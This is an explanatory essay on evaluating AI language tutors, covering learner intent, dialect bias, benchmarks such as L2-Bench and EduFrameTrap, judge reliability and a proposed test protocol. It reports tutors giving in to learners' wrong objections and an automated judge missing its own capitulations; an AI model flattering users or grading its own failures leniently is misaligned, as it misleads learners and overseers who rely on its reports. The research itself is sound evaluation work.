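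There is good evidence that readers are poor at guessing what learners mean. Alizadeh Salteh, Yağız and Sadeghi (2013), in *EFL Teachers’ Reconstruction of Student-Writers’ Intentions in Erroneous Sentences*, took 39 unclear sentences from essays by 13 Iranian students of English. They asked the students, who could answer in their first language, what they had meant, and then had nine university teachers try to work out the meaning from the essays. The teachers fully recovered it in 17% of cases and mostly or entirely missed it in 59%. One student wrote *How we view ourselves as servants food restaurants?*, meaning "How can we make ourselves understood to the staff in restaurants?" A teacher took it as a question about how a servant would judge the food.

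Six of the teachers later saw the same sentences without the essays and missed 60%, so the context had hardly helped. Knowing the students' L1 didn't help either, and *The Problematic of Second Language Errors* (Hamid and Doan, 2014) also found no advantage in it. Alizadeh Salteh's team chose sentences that were hard to understand and counted skipped ones as failures, so teachers would do much better on an ordinary essay. Neither study tested a language model, but a chatbot that turns a garbled sentence into a fluent one is also guessing at the meaning, and the fluency makes the guess harder to notice.

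The learner may not yet be able to express the difference the tutor asks about. Turkish verbs show whether the speaker witnessed an event or heard about it, so "Ali came" is either *Ali geldi* (witnessed) or *Ali gelmiş* (heard). An English speaker who is asked which they meant may have no answer, because English verbs don't mark the difference. But they know how they found out, so the tutor can ask, preferably in their L1, "Did you see Ali arrive, or did someone tell you?"

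Learners also have no special knowledge of what their words convey to other people. A learner who writes *I am boring* may be certain that they meant "I am bored". The tutor should believe them but still correct the sentence, because readers will take it to mean that the writer is dull.

Questions take time to answer, and fifteen of them on one essay are tiresome. The tutor can often give a conditional correction instead: "If you gave up cigarettes, write *I stopped smoking*." This requires no reply and shows the learner how the two forms differ. Direct questions are better kept for sentences where the tutor can't narrow down the meaning, or where a wrong guess would change the message.

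### A learner insists on *I am agree*

Spanish speakers often write *I am agree*, on the pattern of *estoy de acuerdo*. The tutor need not defer to the learner here, because the intended meaning is clear and the question is whether English speakers accept the phrase.

*Norms and varieties of English and TESOL teacher agency* (Hamid, Zhu and Baldauf, 2014) lists five criteria that the linguist Ayo Bamgbose proposed for telling an error from an innovation: how many people use the form, how widely it has spread, whether influential people or media use it, whether reference works record it, and whether people accept it. *I am agree* does well on the first two, because learners in many countries say it. It fails the others, since dictionaries don't record it as standard and even people who say it usually accept the correction.

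If a learner insists that *I am agree* is correct, the tutor should keep the correction, give the reason once and offer a way to check: "Write *I agree*. *Agree* is a verb here, so it doesn't need *am*. Any learner's dictionary will have examples." If the learner still disagrees, the tutor can move on without conceding the point, since repeating the correction is unlikely to persuade them.

*A principled distinction between error and conventionalized innovation in African Englishes* examines forms such as *can be able to* in Black South African English and concludes that forms that began as errors can become conventions of a variety. The Spanish origin of *I am agree* therefore doesn't prove that it is wrong. The tutor should correct it because no established variety has adopted it, though better evidence could change that judgment.

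### A teacher's rule that looks outdated

Suppose a learner writes *I will be late* and says that their teacher accepts only *shall* after *I*. Older school grammars taught this rule, but *I will* is now standard everywhere. The tutor has to explain both what is standard English and what to write for this class, for example by saying, "*I will* is standard English today. *I shall* is more formal but also correct, so you can use it for this teacher's homework."

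Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor can reasonably follow an instructor's conventions. But the models they tested also deferred to students about one time in six when the students cited notes or a teacher to support a false claim in other school subjects.

A tutor can safely go along with a rule that is too strict, because the learner still produces acceptable English, but going along with one that is too permissive is riskier. If the learner reports a rule that *informations* is a correct plural, following it will produce an error in every other setting. The tutor should say that standard English uses *information* and ask for the rule's exact wording, in case the learner has misremembered it.

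Learners may pay attention to only part of a balanced answer. One teacher in the study by Hamid and colleagues described telling students that many people say *a research*, but that it would count as wrong in a textbook or exam. The teacher said that students ignored the rest once they heard the word "exam". It may help to put the two answers on separate lines, labelled "In this class" and "Elsewhere".

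### A learner writes in Indian or Singapore English

The Conversation's *Why universities shouldn’t mark down international students for using non-standard English* explains that Indian English has its own words and constructions, including *prepone* (to bring a meeting forward) and *I am having a house*. Someone who writes *Can we prepone the meeting?* to a colleague in Mumbai has made no error. If the email is going to Toronto, the tutor should suggest *move the meeting forward*, because the reader may not know *prepone*. The tutor should present this as a change for the reader rather than a correction.

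The tutor needs to know who the writer is addressing, and it can't infer this from the writer's name or nationality. Friends in Singapore can ask each other *Can or not?*, but Singapore's schools require standard English, so the same person may want different norms in a chat and an exam. Writers of Indian or Singapore English also make mistakes by the standards of their own variety, and they will want the tutor to catch these.

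Some forms will remain disputed. Hamid and colleagues showed the sentence *I have done a research regarding textbook evaluation* to 17 English teachers from nine places, most of them in Asia. All understood it, but five called *a research* an error, six did not and six were unsure. When a tutor encounters a disputed form, it should describe the disagreement and recommend the form that suits the learner's purpose.

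#### How models treat these varieties

Models tend to steer writers toward American and British English. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), open models rewrote Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and removed 71.5% of the pragmatic markers, expressions that convey social meaning such as politeness or respect for rank. For example, *Kindly revert back* became *Please respond*. Telling the models to preserve such features reduced the losses by 29% without changing the text's meaning, but roughly half of the markers would still be missing. The count covers only 108 listed markers, so it doesn't capture every change.

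*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on texts in ten varieties of English and found a similar pattern in conversation. Missing articles were common in the Indian and Nigerian texts but almost absent from the replies, and the only distinctive features that the models added were American or British. This shows which norm the models adopt when nobody states one, but it isn't evidence of false correction, because a reply doesn't have to copy the writer's dialect. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested three ChatGPT set-ups for English teaching and also report that it defaulted to native-speaker norms.

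Even when a learner names the variety they want, the tutor may not produce it. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) reports that scholars asked ChatGPT for Nigerian English and got Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. If a learner chooses a variety the tutor doesn't know well, the tutor should say so instead of inventing rules for it.

Models may also understand other varieties of English less well than standard American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took general-knowledge questions from MMLU that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in Indian English. The model then answered 91% correctly. Some of that drop would occur with any rewording, because the test used only questions the model had already got right.

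Models can lose more accuracy on learner English than on regional varieties. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted test questions into 18 regional and 20 learner varieties and tested seven models on them. Accuracy fell by up to 12.5% for regional varieties and 46.3% for learner English. These are the worst cases, and because a language model converted the questions, some may have become unclear to any reader. Learner errors can also make answers more stereotyped. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), adding typical learner errors to prompts had this effect on five open models, and further training on text with errors reduced it.

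None of these studies measured how often a tutor marks an acceptable sentence in Indian or Singaporean English as wrong. But together they give writers of these varieties good reason to tell the tutor which standard they are following and to question corrections that ignore it.

### A learner asks for no corrections

When a learner says "Please just talk to me", the tutor should do so. If the learner later asks whether a sentence was right, the tutor should answer honestly. It can also offer a short list of errors at the end, which the learner can decline.

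A tutor can let the conversation bring out errors that would cause a misunderstanding in real life. Suppose an English speaker rehearsing a doctor's visit in Spanish says *Estoy embarazada* ("I'm pregnant") to mean "I'm embarrassed". A tutor playing the doctor can ask how many weeks along the learner is, as a real doctor might, and the learner will discover the problem without a grammar lesson.

Postponing corrections seems to do little harm, though the evidence is thin. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 66 university students, nearly all Czech, that ran alongside their English course. The students held twelve typed chats over four weeks with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), a model from late 2022, while a separate program found their errors. One group saw corrections during the chat, and the other saw a summary immediately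 afterwards.

At the end, each student looked for errors in 25 of their own sentences, about 15 of which were faulty. Students who had received corrections during the chat fixed 3.1 errors on average, and those who had received them afterwards fixed 2.2. This difference could be due to chance, and timing had no detectable effect on the number of errors in the chats. But only 54 students finished, and a trial would need about 230 to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest advantage for immediate correction. It also had no pre-test and no group without corrections, so it can't show how much either group learned.

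Students who received immediate corrections did end with a higher opinion of chatbots for language learning than the other group, at 3.65 compared with 3.08 on a 7-point scale. Some participants in *AI Twin* (2026), a study of English speaking practice, also wanted explicit corrections because these gave them something definite to work on. The paper suggests rephrasing errors during the conversation and explaining them afterwards. One of the commercial tutors in *AI Conversational Tutors in Foreign Language Learning* puts a yellow sign beside a faulty message, and the learner can open the sign or keep talking. Learners who want no corrections at all would need to be able to hide the sign.

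### When the learner is right

Suppose a learner of British English writes *My father is in hospital*, and the tutor adds *the*. The learner objects and links to a British dictionary. The tutor should withdraw the change plainly: "You're right. British English leaves out *the* when someone is a patient. Your sentence was correct." It should also check its other corrections for the same mistake. A vague reply such as "Both can work" would leave the learner unsure which version to keep.

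Learners can also be right without having evidence, and how likely their objections are to be right depends on what they know. Suppose 10 of a tutor's 100 corrections are false. An advanced learner objects to 6 of the 10 false corrections and 9 of the 90 right ones, so 6 of the 15 objections, or 40%, are justified. A beginner who objects to one correction in five, regardless of whether it is right, makes 20 objections, of which only 2, or 10%, are justified.

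In this example, an advanced learner's doubt makes it four times as likely that the correction is false, but the correction is still more likely to be right than wrong. The tutor should check the sentence again, using a reference work or a neutral question in a new conversation. If the check supports the correction, the tutor should keep it. The objection shouldn't influence the answer except by prompting this check.

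### Do learners choose well?

Many teachers would say deferring to learners gives them too much control. Beginners don't know which errors matter most or how people learn languages, so they may choose what feels pleasant over what works. On this view, the tutor should lead, as a piano teacher does.

Learners can misjudge how well a method works, including outside language learning. Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008) had people learn the styles of different painters. Most learned more when the painters' works were mixed together, but most believed that seeing one painter's works in a block had been at least as effective. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), people practising how to lead group discussions overwhelmingly preferred AI feedback to practising alone, although the two groups performed about equally well. In the trial by Kamelabad and colleagues, 72% of the students thought they had learned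 some English from the chatbot, but on average they could fix only 2.6 of about 15 of their own errors.

Leaving feedback entirely to the learner can also favor those who need it least. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students who were training as tutors and could request explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo. Students whose behavior suggested that they would ask for feedback scored higher on the final tests, so those less inclined to ask may have needed the explanations more. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that the feedback had a clear benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations in two of the seven lessons.

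These results are a good reason for the tutor to lead on method, but the learner should still have authority over meaning and goals, because even a complete beginner knows what they were trying to say and why they are studying. Beginners may not know that they can choose which variety of the language to learn, so the tutor should suggest one, such as the variety spoken where they live, and explain that they can change it.

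A sensible default is to give a few corrections at the end of each conversation, starting with errors that make the learner hard to understand. Learners who don't state a preference will still get feedback, and anyone can ask for more, less or none. If a learner says "Interruptions make me nervous", the tutor should accept it, because learners are the best judges of their own feelings, but "Interruptions don't help me learn" is a prediction that the tutor can disagree with. If someone with a writing exam in six weeks only wants to chat, the tutor should point out the conflict and suggest an essay a week. An adult who understands this and still prefers to chat is entitled to do so.

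## How to evaluate a language tutor

A developer can instruct a tutor to correct only real errors, say when it is unsure, and change its answers only for good reasons. The developer then has to test whether the tutor follows these instructions, and can easily mistake a test of one ability for a test of another. For example, a tutor may correct *explained me* when a learner asks about it but drop the correction when the learner objects, and the learner may still be writing *explained me* a month later.

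### Answers, conversations and learning

| Level | What an evaluation must show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Single answer** | The tutor judges a sentence correctly and explains it truthfully | Answers checked by people who know the language |
| **Conversation** | The tutor stays accurate and useful when the learner objects, struggles or changes the subject | Whole dialogues |
| **Later ability** | The learner can do more without the tutor than after other practice | An unaided test and a comparison group |

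A tutor that gives good single answers can still fail over several turns. A learner can talk it out of a correction, or its language can gradually become too hard. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) had models play both tutor and student at set levels of the CEFR, the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), tutors told to keep to a CEFR level drift away from it in long exchanges.

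A good conversation doesn't guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues describe a 2024 system called Ruffle&Riley, in which two AI agents teach from a script. It engaged students more than reading did, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term. Learning also doesn't prove that the tutor's answers were good, because someone who writes in English for an hour a day will probably improve even if the tutor sometimes gives a false reason for a correction.

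Few studies measure learning. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of conversational tutors, in all subjects, by the strongest claim each could support. Seventy-six had evidence about the quality of the teaching or something stronger, and 27 had evidence about what happened next in the task or conversation. Ten measured learning in real people, and only one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the other studies never set out to measure learning, so the low numbers don't mean they failed. But even among the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured learning.

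### L2-Bench

L2-Bench, which Edgell and colleagues released in July 2026, is probably the broadest test of how well models can help with language teaching. It has 1,000 tasks in 12 areas of competence, including planning lessons, presenting grammar, giving feedback and acting as a conversation partner. 221 practitioners in 45 countries, most with over ten years' experience in education, rated 474 of the tasks. On average, they gave the tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the scoring criteria 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy.

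Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria with weights from −10 to 10:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

In one task, a learner asks why they panic when they have to speak English. The positive weights add up to 40: 8 for explaining the anxiety, 7 for suggesting ways to manage it, 7 for showing empathy, 5 for building confidence, 4 for helping learners manage their own learning and 9 for using language at the right level. An answer that does everything except help learners manage their own learning scores 36/40, or 90%. If it is also culturally insensitive, it loses 10 points and scores 26/40, or 65%.

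The table shows the four models with the highest overall scores.

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Tasks posed by learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 68.5% | 80.9% |

The hard tasks are the 267 on which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored below 80%. Selecting tasks this way guarantees that those three models do worse on them. But the other six models weren't used to select the tasks, and they also scored lower on them, by 11 to 13 points, so the tasks do seem harder.

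All nine models were better at planning lessons and activities than at conversation, giving feedback and evaluating learners' performance. GPT 5.4 came second overall but was a worse conversation partner than Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5, which all ranked lower. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for learners choosing a tutor. Teachers pose 71% of the tasks and learners only 9%, or about 90 tasks, which is too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences in the last column.

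The scoring criteria may partly explain the low conversation scores. One of the shared criteria rewards prompt replies, but a judge can't see delay in a written answer. Another deducts 7 points from a reply that "does not include teacher explanations". Taken literally, this penalizes a model for staying in its role as a conversation partner, which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers intended.

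L2-Bench also leaves out much of what this kind of tutor can get wrong. Each task is one request and one answer, so the learner never objects to a correction. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge this and plan tasks with several turns. They also place learning outcomes outside the benchmark's scope. The shared criteria for feedback cover whether it includes explanations, hints and something positive, but not whether the explanations are true or whether the tutor "corrected" something acceptable. Criteria written for individual tasks may cover this, but a high overall score doesn't show that a model rarely invents grammar rules.

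### Other recent benchmarks

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compares comments on student writing from six models with those from university teachers. Its dataset, FeedType, covers 1,966 paragraphs from courses in composition, fiction and English as a second language. The study sorts comments into seven types, such as pointing out mistakes, asking for more detail and giving praise. Most models used most of the types, but in different proportions from the teachers, and none adapted to the stage of the draft or the student's performance as the teachers did.

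The models in this comparison were fairly old, including Gemini 2 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The teachers' comments seem to come from only three people, one for each kind of course. A model that comments differently from a particular teacher may still teach well, so the results are better evidence of differences in style than in quality.

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) tests a tutor at each turn of a conversation. A model played a student working on school mathematics problems. At each turn, it chose at random from nine actions, such as asking for the answer, getting distracted or making an error. A judge then checked the tutor's reply against the rules for that situation. Because each action was equally likely, rare situations came up often enough to measure. If a student normally gets distracted once in 100 turns, 1,000 ordinary turns would contain about 10 cases,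 while 1,000 *SIT-Eval* turns would contain about 111.

All eight tutors in the test struggled most with clarifying ambiguous messages and guiding students through questions. If this carries over to language learning, it matters for sentences like *I stopped to smoke*, where the right correction depends on what the learner meant. Because the test uses equal sampling, the average score doesn't show how often a tutor will fail in ordinary use.

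Benchmarks for language teaching remain less common. *TACT* (2026) presents an English tutor along with a diagnostic test for teaching English as a second language. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) describes an existing benchmark for teaching Chinese, but finds little research on using models to teach African languages with few digital resources.

### How reliable are the judges?

All these tests depend on someone, or some program, deciding whether an answer is good. Researchers often report how well two judges agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

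κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer passes. Suppose two teachers each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, but it can handle many raters who each see only some of the answers:

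α = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

When Edgell and colleagues had practitioners score answers on L2-Bench's criteria, the practitioners agreed 89.8% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.362. Together, these figures imply a chance disagreement of about 16% (1 − 0.102 / 0.16 ≈ 0.36), which would occur if about 91% of verdicts were passes. At that pass rate, the practitioners agreed on most passes but much less on failures, since when one failed an answer on some criterion, a second would have failed it only about 42% of the time.

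Edgell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.746 between their automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the practitioners' majority verdict. Their appendix instead lists 0.719 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.746 for another candidate, DeepSeek V3.2. Either value would usually count as substantial agreement, but this doesn't mean that the model judged better than people. A majority vote removes many of the quirks of individual raters, so it is easier to agree with than a single practitioner. The researchers warn against directly comparing agreement with the majority to agreement between individual practitioners.

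Clear definitions and training can make human judges more consistent. In the FeedType study, two researchers revised their instructions over four pilot rounds and reached an agreement of 0.774 (kappa) on the type of each comment. Judging how much an error matters is harder to standardize. In *FEANEL*, Ye and colleagues had English teachers rate the severity of errors from 1 to 5. On the younger pupils' essays, outside teachers' ratings differed from the reference ratings by an average of 0.99 points. All but one of the models were closer to the reference, although these teachers rated only a subset of the errors.

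#### A judge that missed its own model's failures

Automated judges did much worse in EduFrameTrap, the test of whether tutors give in to pressure. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both the tutors and the judges. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 322 replies of its own that people later classified as capitulations.

Kasneci and Kasneci think that the main cause was a lenient standard rather than favoritism, because GPT-5.2 also missed 200 of 210 capitulations by Claude. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people mainly reviewed replies on which the two judges had disagreed. Nearly all of the 210 were therefore cases that one judge had missed. Across the whole test, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 of Claude's replies and none of its own, although the final capitulation rates of the two tutors were almost equal. GPT-5.2 was lenient toward both tutors but more lenient toward itself, and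 the reason may be that it failed to recognize its own way of giving in.

The two judges also sometimes both passed a bad reply. People checked a random sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 capitulations. If the same share of all replies passed by both judges were capitulations, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of the published 14%. Because the sample was small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 29%.

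The L2-Bench judge's task was easier because it was given an expert's answer and had to decide only whether a reply met one criterion. The EduFrameTrap judges had to decide whether a warm, cautious reply had left out the correction, which people also find hard. A tester can make this easier by asking a narrow question, such as whether a learner would believe, after reading the reply, that *explained me* is standard English. People should then review every case on which the judges disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

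A tester can also check a judge model on replies with known faults. Mussabayev and colleagues did this with dialogues in which the tutor broke the rules about half the time. Their judge was right in 84.4% of cases, with accuracy ranging from 72% on adapting explanations to 100% on responding to emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and judged these dialogues, so a judge may be less accurate on dialogues written by another model. For a language tutor, teachers could write the faulty replies.

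### A proposed test protocol

None of these benchmarks covers all the ways a language tutor can fail. The following protocol synthesizes the research discussed so far, but it is not a published test and still needs a trial.

The tester begins with sentences that learners have actually written, states the target norm for each one and has several competent teachers sort them into sound, faulty and disputed sentences. The tester then combines each kind with three situations:

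| Sentence | Neutral question | Wrong objection | Right objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound:** *My father is in hospital* (British English) | The tutor should accept it | The learner insists that it needs *the*. The tutor should still accept it | The tutor has added *the*, and the learner objects. The tutor should withdraw the change |
| **Faulty:** *My teacher explained me the rule* | The tutor should correct it | The learner insists that it is right. The tutor should keep the correction | The tutor has accepted it, and the learner suggests *to me*. The tutor should admit the mistake |
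| **Disputed:** *Neither the results nor the methodology suggest …* | The tutor should describe both usages | The learner claims that only *suggests* is possible. The tutor should still describe both | The tutor has called *suggest* wrong, and the learner objects. The tutor should withdraw the claim |

A good tutor makes few mistakes, so a test will include few cases where the learner is right to object. To get more, the tester can write a mistake into the tutor's first reply and see how the tutor responds when the learner objects. A model may respond differently when the mistake is its own than when the tester planted it, so the tester should report the two sets of results separately.

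Learners' right and wrong objections should also come in the same forms, including simple insistence, an appeal to a teacher, a request for reassurance and a quotation from a reference work. If learners cite a dictionary only when they are right, a tutor can pass by giving in whenever the word "dictionary" appears. A wrong objection can use a real quotation about a different construction, such as a dictionary entry for *tell* cited to defend *explained me*.

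Each kind of failure needs its own score:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| **False corrections** | Share of sound sentences that the tutor marks as wrong |
| **Missed errors** | Share of faulty sentences that the tutor accepts |
| **One-sided rulings** | Share of disputed sentences for which the tutor presents one usage as the only correct one |
| **True explanations** | Share of explanations that experts accept, including those for right corrections |
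| **Calibration** | Gap between how sure the tutor sounds and how often it is right |
| **Retractions** | Share of rulings that the tutor withdraws, separately for right and wrong objections |

To judge an explanation, experts can apply its rule to a few new sentences. GPT-4's false rule about *most*, for example, fails on *the most expensive of the three*. If the tutor doesn't give its confidence as a percentage, the tester can compare how often it is wrong when it hedges and when it doesn't. The tester should also run every item several times.

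A single combined score would not show what a tutor needs to improve. Even F0.5 only weights needless edits against missed errors, and does not measure explanations or retractions.

#### Why both kinds of objection matter

Suppose two tutors each face 100 wrong objections and 100 right ones:

| | Retracts when the learner is wrong | Retracts when the learner is right | Wrong decisions in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
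| **Tutor X** | 30 | 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| **Tutor Y** | 5 | 10 | 5 + 90 = 95 |

Tutor X distinguishes good objections from bad ones much better than tutor Y does. Tutor X gives in to 30% of wrong objections, and its retraction rate rises by 50 points when the learner is right. Tutor Y gives in to only 5% of wrong objections, but it also refuses to withdraw 90 of its 100 mistakes, so its retraction rate rises by only 5 points. A test that counted only capitulation would still rank tutor Y higher.

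Tutor X isn't better for everyone, though, because real learners don't make equal numbers of right and wrong objections. If 10% of a beginner's objections are right, tutor X makes 29 wrong decisions per 100 objections (27 wrong retractions and 2 wrong refusals), while tutor Y makes about 14. If 40% of an advanced learner's objections are right, tutor X makes 26 wrong decisions and tutor Y makes 39. The two tutors do equally well when about 26% of objections are right.

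For the beginner, a tutor that never gave in would make even fewer wrong decisions, only 10. Stubbornness can therefore also lower the total, so a tester should report both retraction rates. A developer could then aim for a tutor that gives in as rarely as Y when the learner is wrong and as often as X when the learner is right.

### Measuring what learners can do later

The protocol so far tests the tutor. To find out whether the tutor helps people learn, researchers need to randomly assign learners to use it or to do the same amount of other practice. All learners should take an unaided test before they start, another at the end and a third about a month later. The later tests should use new sentences and include free writing or speech.

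Such a trial needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

learners. For a difference of 0.5, that is about 63 in each group. For a difference of 0.2, which could still be worth having, it is about 390. Researchers also need to recruit extra people, since some will drop out.

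No developer can run a trial like this after every update. It would be more practical to run one occasionally to find out which of the quicker measures predict learning. Researchers could, for example, give one group of learners a tutor that makes minimal edits and another group the same tutor with instructions to rewrite freely. If the first group later writes more accurately, developers have a better reason to care about false corrections. If the groups do equally well, it may be more useful to work on something else.

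### Simulated learners

Models can also play the learner, which lets a tester run thousands of conversations overnight. But the model is usually much better at the language than the learner it imitates. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. A simulated beginner may make an article mistake in one sentence and use a flawless conditional in the next, or accept a correction after a hint that would baffle a real beginner.

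Studies in other subjects have found similar problems with simulated students. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations in which simulated primary school pupils showed knowledge that their assigned profiles ruled out, or otherwise broke from those profiles. The conversations were chosen because they contained such lapses, so they don't show how common the lapses are. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that when a model is simply prompted to play a student, most of the differences between learners disappear and the model rarely reproduces their real errors.

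The closest evidence for language learning comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*. They had models imitate 15 real learners of English and scored how closely the resulting essays matched each learner's rate and types of error, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.514, and a small model without special training scored 0.513. Training on learners' essays and corrections raised the small model's score to 0.562, which is still far from a close imitation.

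Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulated learners responded to a teacher's feedback. The trained models produced the right correction 64% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. But a simulated learner scores well on this test by reaching the right answer, whether or not the real learner did. A simulated learner that understood every hint would get a perfect score, but it would make every tutor look effective. The test also covers only the next response, so it doesn't measure what a learner would remember a month later.

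*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Experts who didn't know which errors were real found the simulated ones practically indistinguishable from students' errors, though the simulated errors became less realistic on harder problems. But nobody has shown that models can simulate learners' grammar errors as convincingly, and producing a believable mistake is easier than learning from feedback as a student would.

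Another risk is that a model that both plays the learner and judges the tutor may reward explanations that suit the model rather than a person. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which compares simulated students with 2,000 real tutoring dialogues, warns that it is hard to tell whether a tutor built with simulated students is reliable unless someone has checked those students first.

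How realistic a simulated learner must be depends on the test. A script that says "I'm sure that's right" is enough to test whether a tutor withdraws a correction when the learner objects. A language model can vary the wording or keep the conversation going for fifty turns, as long as someone checks that its objections stay right or wrong as planned. A model shouldn't replace real learners in tests of how well people understand explanations or how much they remember.

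### Private items and model updates

Once a test is public, its sentences and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then do well on a test sentence it was trained on but fail on a similar one from a learner. L2-Bench's tasks and answers are openly available, so Edgell and colleagues included a marker string that lets companies filter them out of training data. They also keep some similar tasks private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

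Outsiders can't check private test items for mistakes, but a tester can publish the method and some sample items, let independent teachers inspect the rest, and retire a portion each year, which can then be made public. Sending items to a company's model reveals them to the company, so the tester should find out whether the company may use them for training.

A result applies only to the version that the tester used. A company can change the model, the hidden instructions or the grammar reference behind a tutor without changing the tutor's name. After each change, the developer should rerun a fixed set of items, including both kinds of objection, and compare the answers one by one. If an update fixes 20 answers and spoils 20 others, the total score stays the same, but learners will encounter 20 new mistakes.

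The automated judge can change too, so testers should save the tutor's old answers and have any new judge rescore them. If the scores rise, the new judge is more lenient, which may explain part of any apparent improvement in the tutor.
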